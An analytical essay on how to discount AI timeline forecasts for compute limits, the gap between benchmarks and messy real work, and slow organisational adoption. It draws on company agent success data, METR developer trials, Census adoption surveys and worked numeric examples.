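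If a forecast has agents doing the work of 100 million full-time employees at human speed, they must work 200 billion hours a year. If the work can happen at any time of day, about 23 million agents running around the clock can do it, which is within even the low estimate. If it must all happen during the same office hours, 100 million agents must run at once, which is possible only in the upper part of the range. If each job also takes three simultaneous attempts, 300 million must run at once, more than the chips could support. Faster agents would reduce these numbers, but training and ordinary chatbot use would compete for the same chips.

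A compute shortage would first appear in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* says one is probably near if current trends continue, especially for agents that must keep a lot of text in memory. Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive, while everyday users move to smaller ones that quickly catch up with today's best. Astra's prices are already higher for long-context work, and the $30 job above would cost $55 at those rates.

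Higher prices would affect some fields more than others. At a 70% success rate, the $400 job with a $100 review is worth automating at up to $180 per attempt, but a $100 job with a $25 review is worth automating only at up to $45. If scarcity raised the price of an attempt from $20 to $60, only the first job would still be worth automating. Forecasts for poorly paid work should therefore move later in a shortage, even if the technology keeps improving. If providers limit each customer's use instead of raising prices, falling list prices no longer predict the date, and the forecaster has to estimate when new data centres will open.

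## Discounting for the difference between test tasks and real work

A system can be reliable and cheap on test tasks and still fail at the job they represent. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for "the usual forecast, updated for Thursday". Last year's files contain three versions of the usual forecast. The newest sales figures are in a colleague's inbox, and the analyst has to persuade the sales team to share its list of likely deals. The finance director sends back anything longer than two pages, a rule nobody has written down. In a test of the same skill, the system gets one clean file and instructions on what the forecast must contain, and its result is graded against a scoring guide.

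The messiness discount is the extra time between when AI passes such a test and when it can do the job. It accounts for unclear requests, scattered information, dependence on other people, unwritten standards, and review by someone who has to accept the result and deal with the consequences.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November 2026, shows how much a model's test scores can differ from its performance in real work. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserves its reasoning, but thezvi's review reports that it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants it to do. The company Every gave it to a 30-person team for their normal coding, writing and design, and nobody who tried it switched back to it. The team found that it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete piece of software. Several users with hard mathematical problems, however, were delighted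 with it. These are informal opinions, but they are what one would expect if the model is strongest on problems that are already well defined.

Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, ran a more careful test. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave the questions to leading agents with thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents' own AI reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that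 an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two papers. Still, a test with an automatic score would have missed most of these faults.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. It describes experiments that try to measure the gap, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are good at revealing odd failures, but they don't produce a number that forecasters can turn into a delay. Records of AI use inside companies come closer to providing one.

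### OpenAI's records of its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates on tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and left out data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as a success even if a person had intervened, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

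A second report, in November, gave success rates for agents working on their own. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI. The other two are estimates from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to those figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
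| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough fit, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon was on course to double every 19 months. Agents became much better at long tasks but did not become dependable on short ones. The 80% estimates are less certain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

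Errors in the classifier's time estimates would affect the 80% horizon most. If the classifier sometimes labels a ten-hour task as three hours and a one-hour task as six, tasks with similar labels will differ widely in actual length, and success will appear to fall more slowly with length than it really does. That lowers the estimated 80% horizon, so labeling errors could explain some of the poor result at 80%.

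An agent's success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

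### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares company records like these with the horizons that benchmark trends imply. He estimates that the real tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The corresponding benchmark horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours.

He raised OpenAI's figure before comparing it, to allow for successes the agents might have had under fair conditions. Some requests from researchers were ambiguous or impossible, and some failures came from faulty tools. This adjustment favors AI, perhaps too much for forecasting real-world use, since ambiguous requests and broken tools are part of the job. His 16-minute figure matches the rough fit above partly by luck, because that fit made no such adjustment.

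Naam projects the benchmark side of the comparison using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview is used instead, the gap is 12-fold at OpenAI and 21-fold at Google, although this compares different models and Mythos Preview is older. The gap is large either way, but the figures of 33 and 41 are less certain than they look.

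Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. If so, a 9-hour benchmark task would take the specialist less than an hour, and only a 3.3-fold gap remains to be explained by messiness. A forecast of when AI will do a month of an experienced employee's work still has to correct for the whole 33-fold gap, because the employee's speed defines the target. A forecast stated in METR's hours needs only the 3.3-fold correction.

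Researchers also choose what to delegate. A five-minute job may be quicker to do than to explain, so they may keep the easy work and delegate the problems they are stuck on. Tasks in the company data would then be unusually hard for their length. They could also be unusually easy, if researchers mostly delegate work that agents already do well. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what people delegate.

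Such changes can easily hide progress or exaggerate it. If half the tasks are technical questions and half are training environments, the rates above give an average of about 50%. If researchers come to trust the agents more and the mix shifts to 30% questions and 70% environments, the average drops to 42% even though the agents haven't changed. Tracking the same kinds of task from month to month would largely solve this problem, but neither company's headline figure is based on such tracking.

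An agent that has a low success rate without help can also be very valuable. In a small poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In a larger survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task has failed to work independently but may still save its user most of a day's work. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against near-term forecasts of AI that works unattended, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that people using AI will do research faster.

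### A constant gap or a growing one

If horizons on real work and on benchmarks double at the same rate, the gap between them adds a fixed delay, as requiring a higher success rate does. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months each. A 41-fold gap takes 19 months. Removing a tenfold difference in how people measure task length cuts the delay at OpenAI to 6 months.

If real-work horizons double more slowly, the delay depends on the target:

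delay = Dr × log2(L ÷ R) − Db × log2(L ÷ B)

where L is the target length, R and B are the present real-work and benchmark horizons, and Dr and Db are their doubling times. The table starts from 16 minutes on real work and 8.8 hours on benchmarks, both at 80% success, with benchmark horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on real work | Delay for 8.8-hour tasks | Delay for 40-hour tasks | Delay for 167-hour tasks |
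|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 25 months | 28 months | 31 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 43 months | 50 months |

A modest difference in growth rate moves the forecast date more than a large error in the initial gap. Halving that gap moves the date in the top row 3.6 months earlier. If growth on real work slows from a doubling every 3.6 months to one every 5 months, the date for month-long tasks moves 13 months later.

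Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than benchmark projections did. Google's results cover only one period, so they can't confirm a trend. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is compatible with Naam's view, because it applies only to well-defined tasks. The gap will widen if developers are speeding up on those tasks but not on others.

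But the evidence for a widening gap comes from one company and covers only a few months. At 50% success, its figures imply a doubling time of five months, not far from the benchmark trend. Five months seems a sensible central assumption for AI research, with 3.6 months as the optimistic case and seven as the cautious one. The benchmark and real-work horizons must also use the same success rate. If a forecaster compares a 50% benchmark horizon with an 80% real-work horizon, the gap already includes the reliability discount, and applying it again would count it twice.

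### Trials with working programmers

Company records can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

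The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the conditions that produced it are still common. The projects were large and had strict standards for testing and documentation, many of them unwritten. The developers already knew the code, so an assistant unfamiliar with it could add little, and they spent time checking and repairing its suggestions. Their mistaken impressions are also a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own gains.

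METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times (1 ÷ 0.82), and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They probably understate the benefit, because some of the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

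Success rates also fall when a reviewer has to accept the work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four people who maintain open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. If half were still rejected, a benchmark score of 70% would mean that around 35% of the work was usable as submitted.

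A 2026 study by He and colleagues reports a much larger effect than METR's trials did. Among 802 developers, it found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. The results don't contradict each other, because METR timed finished tasks and the 2026 study counted pull requests. A developer may double that count without doubling the value by splitting work into smaller pull requests or taking on small jobs that weren't worth doing before.

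### The slowest remaining step

Writing code is one step toward a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how such a large gain can shrink. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ s)

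A 180% increase makes s equal to 2.8. The overall speed-up is then 1.3 if a is about 36%, so the two findings are consistent if coding accounts for roughly a third of the effort behind a release. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%. These figures are illustrative, since 180% is the top of a range and other factors may have held releases back.

The law assumes that people can spend the time they save on the remaining steps, but often someone else does those steps. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day and its two senior engineers can review 12. If AI doubles the writing to 20, the team completes 12, a gain of 20%, and the queue grows by eight changes a day. If the new changes are harder to check and the engineers can review only nine a day, output falls below the original 10. The cost discount accounts for the cost of each hour of review, but not for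 the shortage of people who can do it.

Both forms of the problem appear in AI research. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks and computing power to become the main limits on progress. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of AI research were becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly. METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, so the slowest step may limit one company much more than another.

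AI can run into bottlenecks, but it can also remove them. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance has declined and one team has stopped holding them. Choosing what to work on is harder to hand over to AI. When OpenAI's researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said his main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

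Small overall gains today are weak evidence that gains will stay small. If AI is ten times as fast as people on the steps it handles, automating 36% of the work gives an overall speed-up of 1.5 times, automating 90% gives 5.3 times, and automating all of it gives 10 times. A forecaster can look for this rise by measuring output at the end of the process, such as releases or accepted papers, and by tracking how long finished work waits for a person. If proposals and the wait both double, the next improvement in coding models will add very little to output until review gets faster.

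## Discounting for the time organisations take to adopt

After one firm gets an AI system to do a job well, thousands of others still have to buy it, connect it to their records and change how their staff work. The adoption discount is the delay between that first success and the date when a stated share of organisations has done the same. It applies to forecasts of use and economic effect, but not to forecasts of what AI systems can do.

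### From one firm to the next

Suppose an insurer wants a system that a competitor already uses to settle car claims. The insurer adopts it in steps, one after another, and the table gives an invented duration for each.

| Step | Months today | Months with a far more capable system | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 4 | 3 | Budget rounds and competing bids |
| Data access | 6 | 2 | Permission from whoever controls the records |
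| Security review | 3 | 4 | Testing what the system could do with its access |
| Liability | 3 | 3 | Agreement with lawyers and suppliers on who pays for errors |
| Retraining | 4 | 2 | Practice on real cases |
| Redesign of the work | 10 | 7 | Decisions about who does what |
| Total | 30 | 21 | |

A more capable system saves the most time on data access and retraining, because it can write the connecting software itself and coach staff as they work. The security review takes longer, since a system that pays claims needs more permissions than one that drafts letters. However capable the system is, someone still has to decide who pays when it wrongly rejects a claim. In a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders, described in IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026), 23% of organisations were unclear about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. In some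 professions, licensing rules add another step that only a legislature or regulator can shorten.

Many small firms skip most of these steps. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. About 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Skipping the policy lets them adopt AI quickly, but they may have to write one when they move from using AI to draft emails to using it to handle money.

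### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for a long lag in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they accept that AI may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* describe four stages: the invention of a method, such as the language model; the development of products that use it; early adoption; and the later adaptation of people and institutions. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

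Factory electrification is the classic precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories (*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Electricity's share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Devine (1983) calculates that 45 years had passed by 1929 since the first factory used an electric motor.

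Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from their buildings. In a steam-powered factory, belts and long overhead shafts carried power from one engine to every machine. At first, owners who bought electric motors used each one to turn a section of shaft and kept the old layout, because replacing a plant that still worked wasn't profitable. In the 1920s many firms built new factories with a motor on each machine. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines in the order of the work, and one department could stop without shutting down the rest. Manufacturing output relative to capital and labour had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

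David and Wright also name causes that had little to do with factory layout. The price of electricity fell substantially from about 1914–1917. Hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. So for part of the 45 years, factories were waiting for cheaper power. The price of a given AI ability is already falling several-fold a year, so a forecast that applies the whole lag to AI will put adoption too late.

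The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalised the pattern as the "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a technology like this also has to invest in new procedures, training and data, which accountants mostly don't record as assets. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its processes for a year. Output and measured productivity both drop by 10%, although the ten have built something valuable. If the new processes then let the same 100 people produce 20% more than they originally did, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. The dip and the climb give the curve its J shape. Weak productivity figures today are therefore compatible with large gains later, but they are just as compatible with no gains at all, so the J-curve can't show that a boom is coming.

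### The case for years

Factory owners had to buy and install every motor, whereas a software company can give a new model to all its customers overnight. Those customers have already put the original product through procurement and security review, so each upgrade faces fewer obstacles than the product did.

A capable agent can also do part of its own integration. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents could build it in-house. Someone still has to secure and maintain what the agents build.

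AI companies use their own systems first, and agents already do much of the coding at OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies don't have to negotiate with a supplier and have plenty of staff who understand the tools, so their adoption lag is closer to the minimum than to the average across organisations. Their early use still matters for forecasts of ability, because it can speed up AI research before other industries adopt the systems.

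In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show AI will go on to behave like earlier technologies. She is right, because slow adoption and adoption that is about to take off look alike at the start. But her point only weakens the argument that adoption will take decades, and gives no reason to expect it to take years. Current figures are a better test of how long it will take.

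### Fitting a curve to the Census figures

New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts join. The simplest curve with that shape is

share(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where t0 is the date when half the firms have adopted and k sets the speed. On this curve ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) rises by k every year, so two measurements are enough to fit it.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Fitting a logistic curve to that rise gives a growth rate of k ≈ 0.5 per year. If that rate holds, half of US firms will use AI around the end of 2028 and 90% in spring 2033.

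The rate seems to have been steady. Before November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which produced lower figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that adoption on that question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies a k between 0.5 and 0.6. Models improved greatly over these two years but adoption did not speed up, which is the best current evidence for a long lag.

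Adoption is growing faster among large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows it rising from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October at firms with at least 250 employees, so their k is about 0.7. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects much slower growth among its members. According to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), the OECD put adoption at 20% in 2025 and projects about 45% by 2030, a k of 0.23.

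Electricity's share of factory power grew with a k of about 0.13 in the 1920s, so AI use in US firms appears to be spreading nearly four times as fast. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because historians measured how much of the machinery ran on electricity, while the Census figures count a firm as an AI user if one person there used a chatbot to draft an advertisement.

The curve also assumes that every firm eventually adopts. If only 60% ever do, the same two measurements imply that adoption reaches half of all firms a year later, at the end of 2029, and never reaches 90%.

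Readers could soon mistake a change in wording for a change in adoption. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, and the share answering "yes" fell to 24.2%. Two weeks later, the "yes" share was 25.0%.

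### Use, depth and profit

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers count different things. The Census Bureau gives a four-person firm the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also weights the same answers by employment. Allen cites a survey of individual workers, who may use AI without their employer's knowledge. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) relies on spending records from the company Ramp, which miss free tools and AI built into other software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than a third of the McKinsey respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue.

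| What the figure counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US employer firms (Kent Applied) | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses paying for AI in Ramp's data (St. Louis Fed) | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Firms in the executive survey (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
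| Small businesses from the Goldman Sachs programme (The Tribune) | August 2026 | 86% |
| Respondents' organisations (Tinkoff and colleagues) | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

A forecast that half of US businesses will use AI by the end of 2026 has already come true according to Ramp's data, but is about two years too early according to the Census figures.

Most of this use is shallow. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among the Goldman Sachs businesses, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Deeper use is growing mainly in large organisations. The share of McKinsey respondents in these organisations who reported scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in about ten months, another k of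 roughly 0.7, while the share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Profit has changed even less. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating earnings to it, about the same as a year earlier. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Low use explains much of this. If each of an executive's 1.5 weekly hours with AI replaced two hours of ordinary work, the saving would be 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, or less than 4%. Employees may also spend the saved time on things that earn nothing, and competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers.

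How work is organised also matters. Deloitte found employees who work faster with AI but still follow the same approval procedures, much like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents with the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the J-curve, but the first group had only 92 respondents, and successful firms may simply have more money for redesign.

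AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI, because existing customers buy more. The share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census, rose by 42% in the 11 months to October. If AI companies' sales to businesses had tripled in that time, the average customer's spending would have roughly doubled. But one in five McKinsey respondents said operating costs limit their organisation's use of AI.

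Firms are also better at forecasting their use of AI than its effects. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20–23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to use AI within six months, and 21–25% were using it between June and early October. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in early 2025, although TechInformed reports that firms had been too optimistic in 2023. Forecasts of job cuts were much less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. In 2026, 39% expect cuts. If they overestimate by the same factor, about 17% will see them.

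### From the curve to a delay

If a share s of firms uses a system when it becomes good enough, the time until half of them do is

delay = ln((1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ k

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to produce a company's monthly accounts at a professional standard, reliably and at an acceptable cost, from the start of 2028. If 2% of firms are testing the system by then and k is 0.5, half of firms will use it 7.8 years later, in late 2035. If it instead arrives as an update to an AI product that 25% of firms already use, half will use it 2.2 years later, in early 2030.

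| Share at the start | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6 years | 7.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% | 8.8 years | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 25% | 4.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

The starting share matters as much as the speed, and the argument that software reaches users at once is strongest when applied to that share. For the speed, a k of 0.5 seems a reasonable central value. It may be too high for deep use, since it comes from a survey that counts any use. It may also be too low for a system that works well, because some organisations that have not adopted AI are waiting for it to become more reliable or cheaper. A k of 1 is plausible for upgrades that require little reorganisation, and 0.25 for changes that affect a whole organisation.

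### Marketing copy and medicine

Businesses can adopt AI quickly for marketing because the writer needs no licence and a dull sentence does little damage. A café owner can put a chatbot's advertisement on a website the same evening. Sales and marketing is therefore the most common business function for AI, and 52% of the firms Bonney and colleagues classed as AI users use it there. Only 18% of firms used AI at all in that period, so this is about 9% of all firms. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of AI users using it for written marketing content fell from 74% in 2024 to 65% in 2026, but the share of all surveyed businesses doing so rose from about 41% to 56% because total AI use grew.

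Medicine appears to be adopting AI just as quickly by the Census measure. In early October, according to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the average for all firms, though nursing homes and similar facilities were only about half as likely to use it as doctors' offices and outpatient clinics. But a clinic counts as a user if it drafts appointment letters with AI, which needs no more permission than writing an advertisement. Regulation slows particular activities, such as prescribing and diagnosis. In most places only a licensed clinician may prescribe a drug, and diagnostic software may need a regulator's approval, which depends on evidence from patients. A more capable system can help design a trial and analyse its results, but it can't shorten a two-year follow-up.

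Suppose AI reaches expert level in both marketing copy and medical diagnosis at the start of 2028. If 25% of firms already use products that write marketing copy with AI, and k is 1, half of firms use the improved AI by early 2029. A diagnostic assistant whose work a doctor signs off starts at 10% of clinics with a k of 0.5, and reaches half in mid-2032. A system that diagnoses without a doctor first needs, say, three years for trials and a change in the law. It then starts at 2% of clinics and, with the same k, reaches half in late 2038, almost ten years after marketing copy. Even if every clinic adopted it on the day of approval, they would not have it until the start of 2031. Patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home don't have to wait for clinics or approval, so forecasters have to specify whether their predictions about AI in medicine count these patients.

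## Combining the discounts into one forecast

Most people who ask for a forecast want one number that already accounts for reliability, cost, messy work and slow adoption. One question that requires all four is how many of 100 types of screen-based professional task AI will mainly do in large US firms by the end of 2028.

The forecaster first has to define the terms. The tasks can come from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that has roughly 2,000 detailed items of work, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. The forecaster can keep the professional items that need only a screen and draw 100 at random. "Large" can mean at least 250 employees, the top size class in the Census Bureau's survey. "Mainly" can mean that AI produces more than half of the finished work of that type across all large firms combined, while people at most review and correct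 it.

Under that last definition, the adoption factor has to be a share of task types, not a share of firms. If 40% of firms gave all their work to AI and the rest gave it none, AI would do about 40% of the work of every type, but it would not do most of the work of any type.

### Five factors

share = able × reliable enough × cheap enough × usable in real work × adopted

Each factor is a share of the task types that passed the previous test. For example, "reliable enough" is a share of the task types in which AI can already match a professional.

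| Factor | What AI must do | Cautious | Types left | Fast | Types left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | Match a typical professional on at least half of attempts | 0.7 | 70 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Reliable enough | Succeed as often as the job requires | 0.6 | 42 | 0.85 | 77 |
| Cheap enough | Cost less than the professional, with review included | 0.8 | 34 | 0.95 | 73 |
| Usable in real work | Cope with the firm's own files, people and unwritten rules | 0.6 | 20 | 0.85 | 62 |
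| Adopted | Do more than half of the work by the end of 2028 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.6 | 37 |

The cautious set of inputs gives 8% and the fast set gives 37%. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a list like this.

### Evidence for each input

The discounts for reliability and messy work came out as delays in months, so they need converting. If breadth(t) is the share of task types that AI has reached by date t, then

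factor = breadth(t − delay) ÷ breadth(t)

If AI reaches half of all fields at the start of 2028, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, it will have reached 69% of them by the end of 2028, close to the cautious breadth factor of 0.7. On METR's curve, requiring 80% success adds a delay of eight months, which gives a reliability factor of 0.82. Requiring 95% success adds 18 months and lowers the factor to 0.58, and requiring 99% lowers it to 0.37. The cautious reliability factor of 0.6 therefore suits work that needs about 95% success, and both sets of factors are too generous for work that needs 99%.

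Forecasters can already test the fast value of 0.9 for ability. With the same two-year spread, it implies that AI now matches professionals in about 60% of the task types. If careful tests find 30%, the forecaster has to lower the 0.9.

The cost factor has the highest values because computing is usually cheap compared with an expert's time. The price must be for a version that is reliable enough, including its retries and checks. The best evidence for usability is company records of real tasks. On the bell curve, a usability factor of 0.6 after an 18-month reliability delay adds 11 months. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's records with benchmarks implies a delay of 6 to 18 months if the gap stays constant.

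Adoption is the hardest factor to set. The 40.7% of large firms using AI in Willison's chart includes firms with any use at all, so it doesn't directly justify a factor of 0.4.

Evidence on individual tasks is closer to the question. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that generative AI has spread across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. AI can hardly be doing most of the work of a type that most workers do without it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users rely on AI only to augment tasks, where "users", according to TechInformed, means firms reporting any effect on workers' tasks. For most task types, then, AI does not currently do most of the work.

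There is also little time left. Even at the fast adoption rate of k = 1, AI takes 2.2 years to go from a tenth of the work to half, so a task type that starts at a tenth had to be usable by October 2026 to count. Using 0.4 in the cautious forecast therefore means assuming that many of these abilities will arrive as upgrades to products that firms already use heavily. That seems generous. A value of 0.2 would be easy to defend and would halve the cautious forecast to 4%.

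### Which input matters most

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the other four alone.

| Factor changed | Cautious set with one fast value | Fast set with one cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 10.4% | 28.8% |
| Reliable enough | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Cheap enough | 9.6% | 31.2% |
| Usable in real work | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| Adopted | 12.1% | 24.7% |

Adoption affects the forecast most. Ability and adoption both differ by 0.2 between the two sets of estimates, but because the factors are multiplied, the proportional change is what matters. Raising adoption from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the forecast by 50%, while raising ability from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it by 29%. A forecaster with a week for research would do best to spend most of it on adoption and very little on prices. Still, no single factor accounts for the whole gap between the cautious forecast of 8% and the higher one of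 37%. Raising reliability and usability together doubles the cautious forecast to 16%.

Business leaders' expectations offer a rough outside check. Suppose screen-based professional work takes half of a firm's hours, every task type takes equal time, and AI halves the hours on the types it mainly does. AI then saves 2% of all hours if it mainly does eight task types, and 9% if it mainly does 37. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in early 2026 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. A gain of 1.4% corresponds to about six task types, or fewer if part of it comes from AI that only assists. That is nearer the cautious set, but the check is weak because the survey includes smaller firms and three other countries, and because employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

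### Counting an obstacle twice

A forecaster might replace the first factor with a projected score on the Remote Labor Index, which counts only work that a client would accept. Unreliable systems already score lower on it, so applying the full reliability discount as well would count their unreliability twice.

If the score reaches 50% by the end of 2028, multiplying it by the other four cautious factors gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 6%. If the forecaster raises the reliability and usability factors to 0.8 each, because the score already covers part of both, the result is about 10%.

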